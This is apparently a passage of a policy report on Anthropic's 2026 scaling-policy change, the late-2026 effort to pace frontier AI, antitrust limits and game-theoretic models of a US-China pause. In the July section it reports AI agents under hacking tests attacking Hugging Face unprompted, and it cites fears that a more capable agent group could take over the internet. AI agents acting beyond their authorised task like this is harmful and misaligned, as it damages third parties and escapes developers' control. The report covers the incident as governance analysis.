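Anthropic does not say how long a "significant lead" is. If it were nine months ahead and counted any lead above three months as significant, it would have to pause for at most six months. If the safeguards took eight months, the promise would lapse before they were ready. With a lead of three months or less, the company would not have to pause at all. The rule therefore requires a pause only while the company would still keep a significant lead.

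The second promise requires evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose all of them are careful, but Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all of them 64% of the time with two competitors, 33% with five and 11% with ten. If every developer adopted the same rule, each could end up waiting for the rest. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of the minimum participation rule that solved this problem in the Montreal Protocol.

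### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped clear danger thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

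The company also blamed the US government's shift in attention to competitiveness and growth. It doubted that any company could meet the strictest standards alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

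Critics thought Anthropic had given up the core of its safety policy. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Loosens Safety Pledge to Compete With Its AI Peers* quotes Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, who understood the old pledge to mean that Anthropic would stop building models it could not control. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the change, called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on others, it could have said so.

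The essay, also published on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues in defence that the original aims never relied on ironclad commitments. If politicians came to want strong regulation, they could treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum, and otherwise those practices might be the best anyone could get. This reasonably explains how voluntary safeguards can influence law, but it does not help a rival or a member of the public who believed the pause pledge.

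Anthropic had already made its safeguards conditional in a footnote in October 2024. The larger change in 2026 was to what Anthropic had to do by default. Under the footnote, it had to keep its safeguards unless a rival's carelessness gave it a reason to lower them. Under the 2026 policy, it has to delay only if it is well ahead or has strong evidence that all its relevant rivals are careful. Anthropic therefore no longer has to hold back when it does not know what its rivals are doing.

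The old pledge may also have been weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises the problem of perverse incentives. A company that must pause once it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it. The ambiguous tests that Anthropic described would have made it easy to defend not doing so.

Some checks on Anthropic remain. If it justifies going ahead mainly by comparing its own risks with its rivals', the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, must both approve. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. It also clarified that it was still free to pause when the policy did not require it. The February change removed most of the obligation to pause, so the newsletter Transformer overstated it by calling it "The end of voluntary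 pauses".

### Whether Anthropic defected first

In one respect this was early-mover defection. Anthropic withdrew its promise before the situation it feared had arisen, because it did not want to be the only company holding back and receive the payoff S. The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty acted in much the same way. There is less evidence that Anthropic was seeking a head start. It had already put the safeguards required for its existing models in place, so the change did not release it from an ongoing pause.

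Every company that signed at Seoul had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below its own threshold, and Meta had repeated the promise in its framework. Anthropic's 2026 change is therefore hard to describe as the revision of a promise that others never made. Its pledge had been stricter than theirs mainly because it specified the thresholds and safeguards in more detail and at first made no allowances for rivals. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made such allowances by April 2025, so Anthropic's change was partly a defection and partly a retreat toward terms that its main rivals already had.

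There is little sign that Anthropic's rivals loosened their policies in response. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* repeats that some safeguards are worth much less to society if other developers do not apply them. But both companies already had matching clauses and could have loosened their safeguards without copying Anthropic's policy, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic's example influenced them.

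### How companies differ from states

Companies can change their promises much faster than states can leave treaties with notice periods. Anthropic's board can approve a new policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish it on the day it takes effect. A rival could loosen its own safeguards within days, so it needs little warning to respond. But a rival that had paused training because it expected Anthropic to do the same could not quickly recover the lost months.

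New competitors can also appear quickly, and each one is another company that can trigger a matching clause. In 1922, only a handful of countries could build battleships, and they all knew who the others were. By contrast, DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released a model in January 2025 that rivalled some of the best American ones. Neither it nor any other Chinese developer is on METR's list.

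Frontier developers also depend on investors, who may be unwilling to fund a company through a long pause. A company that could run out of money next year has less reason than most governments to protect cooperation in later years. Anthropic tried to address this problem in 2023 by promising to plan its finances for a pause, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy contains no similar promise.

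Companies differ most from states in having governments above them. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a major change.

A law like this may also encourage companies to put their more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the basic requirements of the California law and the EU's code of practice, and left the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance. Separate documents probably make it less risky for a company to set high standards, but they also make those standards easier to abandon.

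Governments could solve more of the problem by requiring the same safeguards of every developer in their country. Competitors would find it difficult to arrange this among themselves, partly because of antitrust law. But an American law would not bind a developer that trains and sells its models only in China, so American companies could still argue that they were holding back alone.

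## The attempt to slow frontier AI in the second half of 2026

In the second half of 2026, several heads of leading AI companies said they wanted AI to advance more slowly. They called this pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each held back some of their work and promised to let outside evaluators in, but the companies had not agreed on a common pace.

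### From the July letter to the White House accord

Employees of AI companies called for pacing AI development in an open letter at the end of July. That month, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, a swarm of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. The writer Jasmine Sun argued on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that public anger about data centres then merged with worries about safety.

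On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. A slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, he wrote, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then, but an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

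Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wrote that the second was partly "legally challenging" and would need government support.

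Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the plan. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. President Trump refused to support a slowdown. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

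On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms resemble Amodei's first step. They do not limit how fast a company may develop its models.

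### The statements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Anthropic planned to use the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, or how closely a model's behaviour matches human intentions, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. No particular incident had prompted the delay.

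*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes several other measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters for detecting misuse. It was moving more than 100 staff, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers, to safety and security work. It would also wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on future models.

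Amodei also asked Congress for a law requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release, and evaluators would work inside each company. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. No company could pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

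The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise those limits as safeguards and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still reliably monitor what a model was doing, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

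OpenAI wanted to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A better model gives the right words higher probabilities, so it has a lower perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure on 22 November. Diario TI reports that he acknowledged that companies' figures would be hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models' reasoning, much as navies turned to cruisers after the Washington Treaty limited their battleships. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI, argued on ModelTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred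 pacing to a pause.

### Who moved and who followed

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did alone | Embedded evaluators, a delay in pre-training, a pause in general releases, a 14-day wait before using new models in research | A pause in September in training and testing its most capable models, a promise to publish its perplexity figures |
| Did to match a rival | – | Embedded evaluators |
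| Left to agreement between companies | Common safety standards, limits on the rate of progress | Limits on superintelligence, proof of safeguards at each threshold |
| Asked of the law | Testing with power to block, a wait of 60 to 90 days, capability thresholds | No specific role for governments in its November proposal |

OpenAI could quickly match the promise on evaluators because it required little and did not depend on anyone else. A company that admits evaluators can keep training at full speed, and it becomes more attractive to recruits and customers who value openness. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few do so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in that practice.

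Companies have been slow to grant the access they promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access but not everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. METR did review Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff that autumn.

A company that slows down loses time whether or not its rivals follow. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back may lose customers, investors and researchers each week, so none wants to go first even if all would welcome a slowdown. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI mentioned the "real competitive cost" of its September pause and said it could not tell whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

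How long a company can delay depends on how far ahead it is. According to Amodei, the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and they are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the next American one, and any developer still racing continues at its current speed.

| Who slows down | Lead over the nearest developer still racing | Full six-week delays before it catches up |
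|---|---|---|
| The leading American company | 3 months | 2 |
| All American companies | 6 to 12 months | 4 to 8 |

American companies could therefore slow down much more together than any could alone. But the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would use up even their joint lead, unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back. Mowshowitz thinks the Americans have more time, because he doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further once they reached it.

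Six weeks is also a small delay compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Stopping all improvement for six weeks of a year would lower the average rate only from 2 to about 1.8 times the previous year's. Anthropic postponed only one stage of training and continued other research.

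Anthropic also seems unwilling to adopt a long waiting period alone. It imposed a 14-day wait on itself but asked Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. The two rules do not cover exactly the same models, and Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment that might grow longer. Still, Anthropic could have adopted a longer wait without a law, and its decision not to suggests that it expected a competitive loss.

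### Antitrust law and what a statute would change

Competing AI companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between rivals to limit output. A joint delay in releasing models would limit what customers can buy. Customers who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses, and prosecutors can seek prison terms for executives in serious cases.

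Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, holding that nobody can defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An agreement about the pace of technology can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled.

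Antitrust law allows a company to slow down on its own, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Publicly offering to slow down if they do is legally riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, of inviting its main rival to collude. Valassis's chief executive had told investors on a call how the company would set prices if the rival went along. A court might treat safety differently from coupon prices, but a cautious lawyer could still advise against announcing "we will pause if you do". Companies therefore have the most legal freedom to slow down unilaterally, which also leaves them most exposed to rivals that keep going.

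Companies have more legal freedom to agree on technical safety standards, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a standard against its harm to competition. They may also lobby together for a law. But a president cannot make a joint slowdown legal just by encouraging it. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that said government officials had approved of their efforts to raise prices. The September accord would not have protected a joint slowdown either.

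Congress could pass an antitrust exemption that let companies agree on a pace of development. One precedent is from 2020, when the government used the Defense Production Act to give companies an antitrust defence while they coordinated medical supplies. But an exemption would only permit an agreement, so a company could still stay out and gain while the others held back.

A law that required every company to slow down would solve both problems. Companies that separately obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other, and a reluctant company would have to obey too. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a company gains 2 by racing if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival also races. A penalty worth more than 2 would make holding back the better choice in both cases. If evaluators caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be worth more than 4.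 Embedded evaluators do not slow companies down themselves, but by catching violations they reduce the penalty needed to enforce a slowdown.

### The opponents' case

Congress would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass such a law. Trump's objection to the slowdown, as Alberto quotes it, is that "whoever wins AI wins". If the first country to build very powerful AI keeps a lasting advantage, an American slowdown could give that advantage to China. Amodei accepts part of this, since he also wants to prevent authoritarian states from building such AI first. But Trump's argument holds only if the winner can control what it has built, and the Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that.

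The same fear makes the plan unattractive to China. Amodei would pair safety talks with continued chip export controls, so a Chinese official could reasonably see a slowdown as a way to keep China in second place. Japan objected to the naval ratios for a similar reason.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. The accusation has some merit for rules that require expensive audits, which large companies can afford more easily, but less for capability thresholds. Those thresholds would restrain the leading companies first, giving a newcomer that was a year behind a chance to catch up.

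Sacks also answered Amodei in September 2026. The ModelTalk discussion of his reply covers the drawbacks of an 18-month pause, including delayed cancer treatments, and whether product liability could serve the same purpose. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting to keep liability and add regulation. Companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it, but a catastrophe could cost more than any company is worth. The delay in medical benefits is a real drawback, and Amodei himself opened both essays with the diseases AI might cure.

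Some critics thought Amodei's September essay was marketing for Anthropic's upcoming share sale. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. On the day it announced the delay in pre-training, its share price rose by 15.9%. Other news may have moved the price, and the delay came after Anthropic had raised the money. But the rise suggests that investors did not punish the delay, which makes it weaker evidence that the company was making a sacrifice.

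### How much of this is stalemate

The companies' public statements suggest that, as in a stalemate, they would rather have some agreement than none, but they propose different terms. OpenAI wants companies to agree on the limits and measure them partly by perplexity, while Anthropic wants the government to set them by law.

There is less evidence that either company is holding out for better terms. According to Diario TI, Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common standard. At Geneva in 1927, Britain and the United States each named terms the other would not accept. OpenAI, by contrast, has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The companies may also be avoiding detailed talks because of antitrust law, so the lack of an agreement is weak evidence of whether they are willing to compromise.

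The fear of being the only company to hold back explains more. Each company can see that a slowdown would fail without enforcement, so it has little reason to spend months bargaining over the terms. Fearon made the same prediction about governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable.

The companies may not want the same kind of slowdown. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone. Hassabis, however, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would join, and he replied, "I think so," according to Shapira in *Special Report*. Shapira doubts that Hassabis was speaking for his company, because one of its policy leads later answered a call for a coordinated slowdown with a mocking meme.

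Trump's position looks more like deadlock. He has rejected any slowdown, so a compromise between the companies over its terms would not win him over. The accord he signed did not address the pace of AI development.

### The dispute over stopping alone

If no agreement is likely, a careful company has to decide whether to stop anyway. In *Against SURA*, an essay from autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that it should not. SURA, his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is the view that careful companies should stop, careful countries should restrict AI, and safety-minded employees should quit, whatever their rivals do.

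Alexander does favour a pause that everyone joins. In March, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, mocked people who treat every proposal for a mutual pause as a proposal to stop alone. He calls the mutual pause Plan A. In Plan C, the fallback, the careful companies race to get ahead and then use their lead to make AI safe.

His case against SURA, as Mowshowitz summarises it in a reply on his newsletter thezvi, is that Plan A will probably fail, and if the careful companies have already stopped by then, careless ones will build the most powerful AI. The strength of this argument depends on how much safer the careful companies are. Suppose a mutual pause would give a 95% chance of a good outcome, and has a 10% chance of happening if the careful companies keep racing. If they stop, a pause may become more likely.

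| Chance of a good outcome if careful companies race | Chance if they stop and others race | Chance of a mutual pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70% | 64% |
| 85% | 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 45% | 19% |

In the first row, racing gives an overall chance of 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 85% = 86%. Stopping gives 70%, plus 25 percentage points times the chance of a mutual pause, so that chance must reach 64% for stopping to match racing. Stopping is much easier to justify if careful companies make little difference, or if racing is very dangerous whoever leads.

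Alexander is optimistic about careful companies, and put the chance that a really good version of Plan C would work at 90% or more. He put the overall chance of disaster at 25%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought it was wild to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months. That expectation seems to be the weakest part of Alexander's case, because the lead may be only a few months and the company holding it would have to stop improving its models just when they were most valuable.

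In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a leading company stop its capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and products, then start training again if no other company follows. The company can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else.

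A time limit makes going first much less risky. Suppose a company that starts a six-week pause gains 4 if its rivals follow and loses 1 if they don't. It should pause if it thinks the chance that they will follow is above 20%. If the pause were open-ended and the potential loss were 10, the chance would have to be above 71%. Reducing weapons in stages, as Oye advises, limits the risk in the same way.

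Alexander might prefer a promise to pause only if others do. Irving replies that such a promise may not be easier to make, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. But Irving's own plan needs similar evidence when the company decides whether to resume training. A rival could also announce a token pause, or wait six weeks for the first company to give up. Anthropic's delay did not test Irving's idea, because its length depends on Anthropic's own progress on safety, so rivals gain nothing from it by pausing too.

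Mowshowitz starts from the duty not to help build something that might kill everyone, which he thinks only a very good reason could override. He accepts that Plan C matters and would suffer if every careful person stopped. But he argues that one more resignation or a limited pause may have a quite different effect, since it can alert the public while leaving most careful researchers in place. He says he is unsure whether such steps help or hurt Plan C, although he expects reasonable ones to help. That expectation depends on how people react, and he has little evidence for it. Even a few departures could do damage if the most safety-minded staff resign first.

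Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the principle behind Plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) compares it to a symmetric weapon, one that works as well for bad people as for good ones. Any company or country can decide that it is the careful one and must therefore race, and if all of them do, they create the race they say they want to avoid. His argument explains why rivals will not trust a company's good intentions, but it does not show that they would slow down if that company stopped.

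Alexander replied that he had proposed bargaining first, and a pause among the careful companies if that failed. He said he would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and objects that the careful companies are building the same dangerous thing as their rivals. In one of his comparisons, a militia plans to overthrow the government of Mexico before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the militia or arrest it too. But the government in his example can arrest both groups. The American government could restrain every company on its territory, though it has so far declined to slow any of them, and it has no such power over companies in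 China.

It can also make sense for a company that is behind to pause first. If the leader pauses, it risks being overtaken, whereas a pause by the second company gives the leader more room to slow down. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and will hold back only if it can keep a three-month lead. If the second company pauses for three months, the lead grows to five, and the leader can delay for two. If Anthropic were the leader, such a pause would make it more likely to delay under its 2026 policy, which promises a delay only when the company is well ahead.

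However, the second company may have less money to survive a pause, and the leader could keep its longer lead. A third company could also prevent the slowdown if it were only two months behind and kept training, because the leader would still lack the three-month lead it wanted.

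## Models of a pause between the United States and China

American AI companies can slow down only while they stay ahead of Chinese ones, so a longer pause would need both governments to take part. Several researchers have modelled such a pause as a game between two states, each of which can hold back or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Their conclusions range from a race that neither state can escape to a pause that each would choose on its own. The main differences between the models are how likely a state is to win if it races while its rival holds back, and how likely it is to lose control of what it builds.

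### A pause that runs out of time

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. The danger is that one of them secretly keeps improving its AI.

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. It closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

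During an honest pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has 16 times the computing power it had on the first day and does its own research four times as fast. It learns from the leader no faster than before, so its catch-up time falls by only about half, from 12 months to 5.74.

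The payoffs come from a few assumed values. Each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control over AI at a further 4, and expects half of that control unless one country advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
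|---|---|---|
| It advances alone (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses alone (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Now suppose inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. If they find it within the response window, w, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. If they don't, the violator gets 3.2. The chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and a country does best to comply if that chance is at least

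(T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2 = 32%.

The same fraction set the minimum patience in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. To reach 32%, mw must be at least 0.383. If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032 per month, or an average of one finding every 31 months.

Each unit of m, measured in findings a month, lowers a country's payoff by 27. Since the country gains only 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the agreement, it will accept at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The agreement can hold only if 0.383 / w is no more than 0.0556, so the window w must be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

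| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that the agreement cannot hold. In month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would get 0.70 after paying them, less than the 1.0 it would get from an open race.

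While the agreement holds, monitoring makes a secret programme not worth the risk, but 68% of such programmes would still succeed if tried. Cutting that rate to 10% would require 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times the most that either country would pay for. Defence ministries might well refuse an agreement that is stable in the model.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
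|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The other country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. Gan estimates that it would cut the remaining risk by about a third, from the assumed 10% to 6.8%, and raise the payoff from pausing to 2.6. Each country then gains less by cheating and can accept more monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The countries could also agree to a detection standard that tightens over time, or to an earlier restart.

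The idea for the pause comes from Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China stop in 2035 and restart in 2040. None of the changes in the table brings the example close to five years, though the case with cheaper monitoring stops at month 31.8 only because a country that started cheating later could not catch up before the 36-month pause ended.

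The window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a cap on the number of chips would address the cause directly. Both countries would then also have to verify chip production and give up some of the commercial growth that a pause in training alone would allow.

Gan assumed these inputs. No evidence supports the values assigned to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is equally arbitrary. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The dates therefore illustrate the model and do not forecast how long a treaty would last. The claim that growing computing power shortens the window is much more reliable, because it does not depend on the payoffs.

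It is also unclear whether a follower would gain a lasting advantage by cheating. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, even if it waits out the full 36 months. The example therefore applies only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for instance because a country can use it before either side finishes.

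More danger does not always make a pause easier, either. The scenario behind Gan's simulation is far riskier than the game, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race that starts at once and 2.3% after a completed 36-month pause. At those risks, the leader would rather let a violator advance than restart and set off a full race. S is higher than R, as in chicken, so the leader's threat to restart is not credible. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race safe enough for the threat to become credible, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from a pause that they would stop paying for monitoring within days.

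### A follower that is almost an equal

A follower six months behind the leader, with equal computing power and relying entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The monitoring needed to deter a follower is inversely proportional to its catch-up time, so this one requires about 2.7 times as much. Neither country would accept that much monitoring, so the pause cannot start.

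| Share of the follower's early progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None, with half the leader's computing power | 6.0 | It cannot start |
| None, with equal computing power | 4.4 | It cannot start |

Halving the cost of monitoring would let the last pair begin a pause, because they would need a window of only 3.45 months. The pause would last about five months by Gan's formula.

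If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the violator ahead at once. The window is zero, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how big a lead a violator needs before its rival can no longer recover. Suppose the lead must equal the progress a country makes in its first L months at full speed. With research speed doubling every year, a violator that starts in month d of the pause needs

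12 × log₂[1 + (2^(L/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)] months

to build it. If L is 12, this is 12 months at the start of the pause, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two.

| Lead that settles the contest (months of full-speed progress) | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| 6 | It cannot start |
| 9 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12.4 |
| 18 | 22.8 |

Two equal countries can pause only if the lead a violator would need to win is at least as long as the critical window of 6.89 months. They can therefore pause if winning would take a year's progress, but if six months' progress is enough, they cannot unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

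Equal stakes make an agreement easier. If the leader expects to get 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat. The last month then falls from 18.9 to 10.8, and to 2.9 if the leader expects 60%.

### Models that reach other conclusions

Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND, ask when the race is one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. Two identical countries each develop it at a normal pace or an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 1 − x. If either accelerates, both bear a cost, c, for the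 added danger. Accelerating alone pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Its expected gain, before accounting for the danger, is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If the danger reduces its expected payoff by less than 2.4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the reduction is larger, the game is a stag hunt, and both countries will keep to the normal pace if each trusts the other to do so.

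In this model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is accelerating cannot make itself safer by holding back, so it accelerates too, however bad the consequences. A race is therefore always possible, even when both countries would prefer to avoid it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes that assumption by making the danger depend on how careful the winner was. In the model, the winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and none if it paused. A state that pauses against a racing rival might still win, so pausing makes catastrophe less likely. The paper measures the harm from losing control in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two equal states, its formulas give the thresholds below.

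| Assumptions | Chance of winning for a state that races alone | Cost above which a mutual pause holds | Cost above which a state should pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, technology fairly predictable | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, technology less predictable | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, technology fairly predictable | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

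Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, they are in a stag hunt. Above the second, both pause without needing to trust each other. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

The second threshold depends on a loose definition of a pause. In the top row, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and its version is always safe. That is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium. If a paused state had no chance of winning, pausing against a racing rival would not reduce the danger, and racing would be better at any cost of catastrophe. A mutual pause would still hold at any cost of catastrophe above about 2.3 if a state that raced alone were certain to win and two paused states had equal chances of an eventual safe win.

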